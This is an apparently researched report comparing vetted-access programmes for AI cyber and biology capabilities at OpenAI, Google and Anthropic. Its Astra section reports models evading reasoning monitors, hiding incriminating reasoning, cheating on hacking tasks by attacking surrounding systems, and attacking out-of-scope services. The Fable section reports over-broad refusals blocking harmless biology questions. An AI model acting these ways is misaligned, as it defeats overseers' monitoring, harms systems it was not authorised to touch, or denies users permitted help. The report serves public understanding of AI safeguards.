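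- *Trained refusals.* Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Sol refused 59%.
- *Stricter treatment of suspect accounts.* For users whom OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a wider range of security requests, and the monitoring takes more context into account.
- *Classifiers and later review.* These continue from earlier models, with better handling of misuse that someone spreads over several conversations.
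- *Monitoring of the model itself.* Further classifiers read Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop what looks unauthorised.

About one jailbreak in twelve still got past the refusals, so the later layers are needed. The last of them has a known weakness. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also presents evidence that Astra misbehaves less to begin with. Testers gave it extremely hard hacking tasks that it could be tempted to cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to the system card,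 the technical report it publishes with a model.

At launch, the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as secure code review but not for creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI said access through Blue would follow.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched GPT‑6 Cyber, the specialised model of the new generation, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model finds exploitable flaws and stays within the scope that researchers set. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates this model Critical too.

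In OpenAI's largest demonstration, the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. It also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Android Central reports that the general model Astra scored 42.4% on the same benchmark, so if the settings were comparable, more of the gain came from the new generation of models than from specialised training.

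GPT-6 Cyber complied with requests far more often than Astra. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that it carried out 96% of requests to build exploits and 97% of authorised red-teaming requests. It also completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, which requires working attacks on applications such as GitLab and PostgreSQL over a network. It failed only one task, which implies a set of about 20. Astra under Blue refused every task, but this comparison makes GPT-6 Cyber look better than it should. Blue did not generally relax Astra's safeguards in November, so Astra was tested with its standard protections on.

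The training also addressed the risk that a permissive agent would attack systems it was not asked to touch. It included a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber left services outside the approved scope alone in 99.93% of cases, and in all cases when it also received standing instructions for deployment. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Red customers had been using since August, did so in 94.49% of cases without such instructions, which means it attacked something out of scope in about one test in eighteen.

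Only some Red customers got GPT-6 Cyber at first. OpenAI told reporters that these customers face extra identity and account checks, and that the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

### What each tier unlocked in late November

OpenAI often changes which models are in each tier. The table shows the tiers as of 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's help page. "Reduced refusals" is the company's term for lighter safeguards on security requests.

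| Model | Public tier | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models; GPT-6 Sol; GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
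| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only; OpenAI removes it from the API on 1 February 2027 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

In August, Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model. By the end of November, a customer with Blue alone got nothing extra on any model newer than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

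The exception in the second row was new. On 21 November OpenAI still reserved reduced refusals on Astra for Red customers and wrote that it was working on extending them to Blue. Nine days later it had extended them only to Blue users whose organisation already had Red approval. This helps a bank that employs a few testers and many defenders, but not an individual or a hospital with Blue alone. By then, nearly three months had passed since OpenAI said that Blue access to Astra's advanced abilities would follow the first tests.

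### Getting in, and the rules inside

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. The applicant then turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and registers at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard, a small device that proves its holder is present. A passkey stored in software does not count. The identity check comes next, and passing it does not guarantee approval. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

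Organisations apply through an administrator, who may have to describe the company's security capabilities, its planned work and the workspace it will use. One approval covers both the API and OpenAI's own products, but an administrator must still turn the tier on for chosen employees or projects. Red adds stronger verification and access controls. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also verifies the organisation's security setup and accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

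Even then, each request starts with standard safeguards on the newer models. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, users have to turn on a Daybreak switch. A program that calls the model has to name the tier in its request. With older models, an approved program that named no tier got the highest one available to it, but OpenAI ended this with GPT-6.1 Terra. Because the Codex switch is off by default, the restrictions on hacking still apply when an engineer with Red access asks for help with a billing page.

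Customers may use Daybreak only for internal work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access, relay requests for others or build Daybreak into a product. A separate partner programme covers services for outside customers. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy counts exceeding a granted permission as abuse, even when the task is ordinary security work. Identity checks and hardware keys cannot enforce that rule, so OpenAI depends on monitoring.

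Approval does not include zero data retention, and organisations with zero data retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. CyberScoop reports that in late October OpenAI began telling members it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that OpenAI could train models on their work and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. The researchers' reading was fair, because OpenAI had mentioned improving models and strengthening safeguards in the same sentence of its original message.

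### "Democratized access" and the Red tier

In its April announcement, OpenAI named "democratized access" as the programme's first principle. It wanted to make its tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, and to "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". OpenAI said it would decide access using clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, increasingly automate the process, and make the benefits available to defenders "large and small". Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) added that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

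As of August, Blue fit this principle fairly well. Individuals could apply, and most of the requirements were yes-or-no criteria. By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). With *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI also offered subsidised access to defenders of essential services, including water utilities and community banks that cannot buy what a large enterprise can.

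The Red tier fits it badly. When OpenAI announced the tier in August, it described both Blue and Red as available to approved individuals and organisations. By November, only businesses could apply for Red. A few individuals had access "as an exception", but others could not request it. One factor OpenAI weighs for either tier is whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, a judgement that will usually favour a large vendor over a lone researcher. GPT-6 Cyber requires a second approval, and OpenAI's help page lists no criteria for it beyond the security setup.

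OpenAI never promised everyone its most permissive models. It said in its April post that these need more restrictive deployments, and the results on GPT-5.6-Cyber's scope violations are a good reason for caution. But its principle also covered how it would choose who gets access. In the same post, it rejected the idea that it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and it does something close to that for Red.

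The stronger objection concerns Blue, the tier meant for most defenders. Some security researchers complain that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. TechCrunch reported this complaint, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats it. The complaint grows stronger with every new general model that OpenAI leaves out of Blue. Anthropic now offers individual defenders more access than OpenAI does, a reversal since April. An individual with a paid Claude account can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, while an individual with Daybreak Blue gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the same safeguards as any other customer.

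## Google's Fairwind Program

Google set up its vetted tier months after Anthropic and OpenAI, and it first restricted a different kind of model, a small one specialised in security. It announced the model in July 2026 for approved organisations to use inside CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and repairing flaws. Ten weeks later Google had a general model that did better at some of the same work, and it gave approved defenders a version without cyber safeguards.

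### A small model inside a managed tool

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI* reports that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Google at first ruled out a separate frontier model for security. Francis DeSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, said the company's general models had become good in every domain. On 21 July Google nevertheless introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of 3.5 Flash trained further on security tasks. 3.5 Flash belongs to Google's smaller and cheaper line, so strictly speaking the company still had no separate frontier model for security.

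*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) gives a technical reason for starting with a small model. To find a deep flaw in a large codebase, an agent has to follow a huge number of paths the program could take, and relying on one call to an expensive model creates a bottleneck. CodeMender instead calls the cheaper model several times and merges the findings into one report. With up to five calls per report, CodeMender was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, although Google took rival developers' scores from their own publications.

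Although the model was small, Google's cloud security researchers used it to find, within two hours, flaws in Google's public interfaces that let an outsider run code, and another flaw in a sensitive internal service. The model then wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard memory protections. Google planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, and only through CodeMender. CodeMender itself was less restricted. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) describes a preview in which customers could run it with ordinary Gemini models.

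A managed tool lets the provider write the instructions, limit what the model can connect to and decide what the customer receives. The provider loses this control when customers use a model directly, which is also why Anthropic put Mythos 5 behind Claude Security in August. The control matters most when the agent checks its findings, because the agent often has to attack a flaw to confirm it. A managed tool can run the attack in an isolated environment, delete it, and return only a report and a patch.

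Such a tool still can't verify that the customer owns the code. Someone could submit a copy of an open-source program that a hospital uses, then use the report of an unpatched flaw to start planning an attack on the hospital. Even the patch would reveal the flaw, because it shows which lines were wrong. The attacker would have to build the exploit elsewhere, so the tool makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

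### The V8 test

Google compared three models on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, running each the same number of times. Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed issues, the ordinary 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Ten of the 55 were issues that neither of the other models found.

The test counts the different flaws each model finds in a fixed number of runs, so a model that keeps finding the same flaw scores lower, a weakness Popa and Flynn describe as common. It does not equalise cost. Google presents Flash Cyber as the cheap alternative to large models, so a comparison at equal spending might have put it further ahead of Opus. The count also leaves out how serious the flaws were and how many false alarms people had to check. Nobody knows how many flaws V8 contains, so the test can't show what share any model found.

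The lead over the ordinary Flash model could also be luck. If the counts vary between repeats as independent random events do, the difference between 55 and 47 has a standard deviation of about 10, which is more than the gap of 8. The gap of 19 over Opus 4.6 is about two standard deviations and harder to dismiss as luck, but Google had an advantage with its own code. Popa and Flynn cite Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, as an example of the code Google's models learn to read, and V8 is part of Chromium.

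Opus 4.6 was also an old model to compare against by July. In a related test on new changes to Chrome's code, Google left out later rival models because their safeguards made them refuse the task. Google was trying to secure its own browser, so this is another case of safeguards on publicly available models blocking defensive work.

The comparison between Google's own two models matters most for vetted access. The ordinary Flash found 85% as many issues as the restricted Flash Cyber, so on this measure Google held back little by restricting it. Epoch AI found a similar pattern with Mythos Preview, whose clearest lead was in building exploits. Popa and Flynn report one impressive exploit by Flash Cyber but give no exploit counts to show how far it beats the ordinary model.

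### Who gets in

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September with a newer specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. That is several times the membership of Project Glasswing in June, but only about a third of the number of organisations and workspaces in Daybreak at the time. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names three groups that Google puts first:

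- governments and national cyber authorities;
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance;
- core technology platforms, whose software millions of others depend on.

The new model performed about as well as much larger ones. SiliconANGLE reports that it scored 86.2% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Today's *Google introduces Fairwind programme to strengthen cyber defence with Gemini 3.8 Flash* reports that it scored 47.2% on CWE-Bench, which tests repairs, compared with 47.8% for an unnamed leading frontier model.

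According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, an organisation applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google directs applicants who aren't yet customers to its Google Cloud getting-started guide. It then runs a background check, verifying the organisation's security history and reviewing its record of ethical operations. Approved partners may carry out certain dual-use tasks for defence or academic research, including authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis.

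Google also allows only a partner's internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams to use the model. The partner must track who has access and what they do with it. Each person signs in individually, with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Partners may not share, redistribute or sell access.

These terms are written for organisations and do not describe how a researcher working alone could qualify, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals apply for their defensive tiers. Fairwind also has no named tiers like theirs, although partners do not all get the same models at the same time.

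Google has published less about its selection than about its rules. It promises to answer "eligible partners who meet our criteria", but the terms name only the subjects of the background check, without saying what proof is enough or what would disqualify an applicant. Anthropic lists the certifications and documents it accepts. Flynn's launch post gives the number of partners, 650, but not how many organisations applied or how many Google turned down, so the selection could have been strict or minimal. Neither launch post for the Flash Cyber models includes a refusal rate, so a hospital deciding whether to apply cannot compare how often they and the ordinary models refuse requests. It can make that comparison between OpenAI's tiers for at least one kind of request.

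### When the general model overtook the specialised one

On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a large general model. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Argon beat 3.8 Flash Cyber in a penetration test by Wiz, Google's cloud security platform. Argon was better at mapping a live web system, finding its flaws and producing evidence for them. It also scored 68% on CWE-bench, about 20 points more than 3.8 Flash Cyber scored four weeks earlier, though the two scores are comparable only if Google used the same version of the test.

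DeSouza had been right about general models, and this undermined the July design. Google could restrict Flash Cyber without inconveniencing ordinary customers because few of them needed it. But it wanted to sell Argon to everyone, for law, finance and programming as well as security.

Google's solution resembled the one Anthropic had adopted in June with Fable and Mythos. It offered some Fairwind defenders and its own teams a version of Argon without cyber "guardrails", Google's word for safeguards (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Other customers had to wait for the version with guardrails, which Google released on 13 October. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published the same day, sets out Google's approach to safety.

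CodeMender, the managed tool, also seems to have become less central. In July it was to be the only way to reach the restricted model, but the Fairwind terms describe it as something partners *can* use with that model. Some of the permitted work, such as simulating an attacker, would not fit a tool for scanning and repairing code. Partners who work outside CodeMender have more freedom, and Google has to rely more on its background checks and on the partners' own records of use.

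### Safeguards on the public Gemini 4 models

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, like OpenAI's framework, includes a capability threshold for cyberattacks. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At the first cyber level, a model could significantly help people who attempt high-impact attacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google as finding that it could not rule out that the new model, without safeguards, was approaching this level.

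The public version therefore has several layers of protection in addition to its training. Classifiers and probes check for signs of misuse. Simpler filters match fixed patterns, in part through YARA rules, which malware analysts use to recognise known malicious code. Other monitors check the model's reasoning. After release, Google watches for deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts responsible. Google's earlier paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that the company does not depend on trained refusals alone because training techniques at the time were not robust enough to make models reliably reject harmful requests. Carbon, Argon's successor, builds on the same framework.

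Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates how much cyber misuse these safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Mowshowitz praised the report's length (217 pages) but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also found its description of the safeguards vague, which he put down to trade secrets. A security engineer can therefore learn what kinds of filter Google uses more easily than which requests those filters stop. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 is more useful for finding out what is blocked.

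### Gemini 4 Carbon's limited release

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, two weeks after Argon's public release, and again gave a small group of defenders access first.

| Announced in 2026 | Model | First users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender | None; customers could use CodeMender with ordinary Gemini models |
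| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners | None; same alternative |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Some Fairwind defenders, with a version without cyber safeguards | Guarded version from 13 October |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | A subset of cyber defenders | Public version in November |

Google gave safety as the reason for the delay. ETV Bharat's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Its Latest Powerful And Cybersecurity-Focused AI Model* (2026) reproduces a post in which Google DeepMind wrote that feedback from the defenders would help it "iterate on guardrails" before it expanded access. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym without guardrails, about six points above GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI restricts to some Red customers. The two companies may have used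 different settings, but Carbon's score at least suggests that the version without guardrails belonged in a vetted tier.

Other details look more like an ordinary staged launch. Google had already set the price, and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's new AI model for finding, fixing* quotes its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promising wider availability "soon". The announcement also coincided with Google's quarterly earnings report, so the company could show investors a model at the top of an independent ranking before most customers could try it. Clubic's *Deux semaines après Gemini 4 Argon, Google frappe déjà un nouveau coup* adds that the first defenders were to receive the model with its safeguards on, although Google had measured the published scores with them off. If that is correct, these defenders were mainly helping to test the future public product, rather than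 getting an ability that Google meant to keep from everyone else.

By November, subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan and paying developers and businesses could use Carbon, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available*. The October limit is therefore best described as a staged launch with a safety purpose. How much it improved safety depends on what Google changed in the safeguards during those weeks, and in October Google could only promise such changes. The longer-lasting restriction is on a separate version of Carbon for security work, which Google offers through Fairwind, according to India TV News' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers*. This version can trace how flaws in different systems combine into one attack, and it writes patches that have already passed checks.

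## Vetted access to biological capabilities

The cyber programmes rely on permission from the owner of the system being tested, such as a bank. Nobody can give equivalent permission to grow a more dangerous virus, so a developer has to judge whether the research is legitimate and whether the institution behind it supervises its staff properly. OpenAI and Anthropic were both running vetted access programmes for biology by autumn 2026. Google's Fairwind Program admits only a partner's security, incident response and penetration testing teams, so biologists cannot use it.

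### Why biology is harder to gate

Useful and harmful work in biology often share the same materials and steps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Blocking questions about isolating venom toxins would have obstructed their work, but allowing them could help a poisoner. Exploits pose the same problem in security, but many defenders do only patching and log analysis and never need an exploit, whereas makers of live vaccines can't avoid working with the pathogen.

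The damage is also harder to undo. The argument for giving software defenders early access is that they can repair flaws before attackers find them, and an installed patch stops the attack for good. The nearest equivalent in biology is a vaccine or drug, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the usual time from choosing a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Even the target of the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to speed up vaccines against new epidemics, is more than three months. A head start of a few months, like the one Mythos Preview gave software defenders, would therefore achieve much less against a new pathogen.

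Biological capabilities are easier to protect than cyber capabilities in one respect, because getting an answer from the model is only one of several obstacles to misuse. A criminal with a working exploit needs little more than a computer, while someone with instructions for a pathogen still needs a laboratory, practical skill and often synthetic DNA, which a supplier can refuse to sell.

Those physical steps are also why the applicant's institution matters. An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a virologist at a known university, but not what the virologist does with the model's advice in the lab. Colleagues, safety officers and managers are better placed to notice that. Such vetting probably works better against a rogue employee or an outsider than against a government. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and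 chemical weapons programmes, and a state could use a respectable institute with perfect paperwork as a front for one.

### OpenAI's access to general models

OpenAI tightened its biology safeguards before it set up any cyber programme. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework. *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an OpenAI help page that refers to that model's system card, describes a plan to offer selected institutions a less restricted service. OpenAI acknowledges there that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

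The current route for general models is Trusted Access for Biology Research, which is open only to organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a property company that wants help with virology would have to justify its request.

The approved uses are broad, including vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health work, biosafety, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors assessing biotech companies. A customer may use the access only for the activities it described in its application. OpenAI's terms define these purposes but don't list which blocked requests approval unlocks, so a laboratory may not know before joining whether it will be able to make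 the requests it needs.

OpenAI also sets conditions on how the customer governs itself, and these go further than a check on who is applying. The organisation must have:

- misconduct policies and ways to report concerns, such as an anonymous channel;
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties and, where appropriate, background checks;
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

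The organisation must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach of the terms. The weakness of this duty is that the organisation that first notices misuse may lose its access by reporting it. OpenAI tries to counter this with contract terms. False information in the application is a material breach, and most customers must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that violated the terms. OpenAI may also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

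### GPT-Rosalind

For more advanced work, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a series of models specialised in the life sciences. OpenAI announced it on 16 April 2026, two days after GPT-5.4-Cyber. The research preview was open only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and early users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

OpenAI's early cyber models differed from its general models mainly by refusing fewer requests. OpenAI presents Rosalind, by contrast, as better at biology than its general models. The launch results support this only in part. On LABBench2, which tests research tasks such as searching databases and designing protocols, Rosalind beat the general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. Its largest gain was in designing the DNA and enzymes for a cloning experiment.

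OpenAI also tested Rosalind with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences, which the model could not have seen in training. Rosalind had to predict what a sequence does and write new ones. OpenAI compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. Rosalind's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile for prediction and around the 84th for writing sequences. If the experts had fewer attempts, counting only the best of ten overstates how well Rosalind did against them.

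OpenAI restricts the model, but anyone can use the accompanying free plugin with the general models. The plugin connects the coding agent Codex to more than 50 scientific databases and tools.

On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. To be eligible, an organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI and a successful review. A separate academic plan covers university laboratories without an Enterprise agreement, but only in the United States. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers inside the programme, which makes three levels of vetted biology access.

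| Level of access | Models | Intended work | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | General models | The research named in the application | Insider-risk controls; 24-hour reporting |
| Rosalind Discovery | Rosalind 5.5 | Reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols, planning experiments | Its own safeguards; stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research; GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations | "Frontier biological work" | Its own safeguards; a further review for customers moving up from Discovery |

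OpenAI monitors the lower Rosalind tier more strictly, probably because it knows less about Discovery customers, who have not passed the Research review. Monitoring and vetting can partly substitute for each other, and a developer can choose which to rely on.

For a biologist at a drug company to get GPT-6 Rosalind Research, an employee with authority to represent the company must apply, verify the organisation and describe the research. OpenAI decides which tier the company qualifies for. A verified owner or administrator then separately accepts the terms and authorises activation. In an Enterprise workspace, OpenAI advises keeping Rosalind off by default and turning it on only for approved users. The new model also starts with a two-week preview, during which it is off until an administrator enables it. API access needs separate approval.

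Much of this procedure controls who inside the company can use the model. Similarly, when OpenAI approves one university laboratory, the approval does not extend to everyone with the same email domain. All customers may use Rosalind only for internal work by authorised staff, not in products for outside users. Approval does not include zero data retention.

### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI has a separate programme for people who build defences against epidemics and biological attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted developers and helps them launch their tools. Qualified teams from universities, charities, companies and government-linked bodies anywhere may apply. OpenAI wants projects on early detection, screening, modelling how diseases spread, and slowing outbreaks without drugs.

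Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, screens orders for synthetic DNA. Comparing an order with a list of known pathogens can miss a new design, so the company tries to work out what the sequence would do. This screening can help stop someone from turning a dangerous design into physical DNA, even if the design came from a model that anyone can download.

OpenAI has also given access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help identify better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which runs the 100 Days Mission, has access for its vaccine work. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add Rosalind to a protein-engineering platform that will screen mutant enzymes for therapies, countermeasures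 and "emerging biothreat characterization".

Johns Hopkins's last purpose, finding out how dangerous a new threat could be, is highly dual-use. Scientists may have to ask questions that an attacker would also ask, so OpenAI has to trust the institution.

This is the differential access strategy from *Asymmetry by Design*, but it works more slowly in biology than in software. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it the same week, but a biodefence developer has to persuade DNA suppliers, hospitals or governments to adopt what it builds.

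### Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

OpenAI built specialised biology models and chose who could use them. Anthropic instead released a general model, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology use blocked, then restored access in stages. At the launch on 9 June 2026, the system passed flagged biology questions to Claude Opus 4.8. By August it was passing them to Opus 5, a stronger model, so users lost less when a question was flagged.

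The day after the launch, the Pakistani newspaper The News International published *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash over the rerouting of biology and chemistry questions, but attributes it to AI researchers, not biologists. Anthropic later wrote that it had known the blocks would frustrate legitimate biology users.

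Anthropic defends the decision by citing the model's capabilities. Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's tests showed that it could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere. The company did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones, so it could either release the model with a very broad filter or hold it back for weeks or months while it built a better classifier. It released the model so that programmers, lawyers and everyone else could use it in the meantime.

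This reasoning is sound for research. Virologists would not have had Fable's help in June under either plan, and delaying the release would only have kept the model from other people as well. The reasoning is less convincing for everyday questions. Explaining a blood test to a patient is not close to any dangerous capability, yet Anthropic took two months to let most such questions through.

To do this, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that define what it blocks, and described the harmless uses in much more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but did not publish a figure for how often that check failed.

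### What the 85% counts

Anthropic announced the revised classifier on 7 August and wrote that, in its own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this as a cut of about 85% in biology blocks. On 1 September, Anthropic described the same improvement more narrowly, writing that the new safeguards fire 85% less often than Fable 5's original ones on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

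These are different claims. Suppose that before the update there were 100 fallbacks, 60 on elementary questions and 40 on research. Under the September wording, the 60 would fall to 9 and the 40 would stay, leaving 49, a cut of about half. Under the August wording, only 15 of the 100 would be left. Since Anthropic meant to keep blocking research, both statements can hold only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions. That's plausible, because people asking about symptoms must far outnumber virologists. It would also mean the launch filter mostly caught people who posed no risk.

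On either reading, the figure measures how many fallbacks disappeared. Readers can't use it to work out the share of biology questions that Fable now answers, because Anthropic published no total. It also doesn't show how professional research was affected, and scientists may have noticed no change.

After the update, Anthropic still sent requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and wrote that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. When it offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions three weeks later, it told researchers in biology and chemistry that they would still be limited to Opus models.

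Fable 5.2, released in November, narrowed the blocks again. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on three of its products. Most biology research tasks still went to Opus 5. The 40% can't be added to the earlier cut because the September figure covers only elementary questions, while the November figure covers biology blocks in general.

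### Mythos for life scientists

Biologists who need more than Opus offers can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. By late August it had enrolled its first participants. On 1 September Anthropic named Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, as the programme's model. Approved users get safeguards meant for professional research and development, while all other restrictions, including those on hacking, stay in place. Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to US customers, including within the programme.

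The system card for Mythos 5.1 explains the caution. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. The evidence included attempts by experts to get dangerous help, automated tests, and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI specialists to see whether the models could match human experts.

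Anthropic did not publish an independent assessment of this judgement. For automated AI research, it could cite testing by the evaluator METR in the same card. An outside check would matter more for biology, because approved scientists get a model that Anthropic believes could already help a beginner make a known weapon.

Molecular design, one of the categories that Fable blocks, is the clearest example of what other biologists go without. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, and a molecule that does this is called a binder. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders with open-source tools and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. On three targets, the binders bound about ten times more strongly than the best entries in competitions run by the company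 Adaptyv Bio.

One of those three targets was a protein from the Nipah virus. Anthropic compared its binder for this protein only with entries aimed at the same part of it, and a competitor's design for a different part was about as strong. Blocking a virus protein is a sensible way to look for a treatment, but a request to design such a binder combines virology with molecular design, so Fable would probably send it to Opus.

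The difference between the restricted model and the Opus line has since become small on at least one test. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives results for designing new binders within 24 hours:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 79.1% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 82.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 85.1% |

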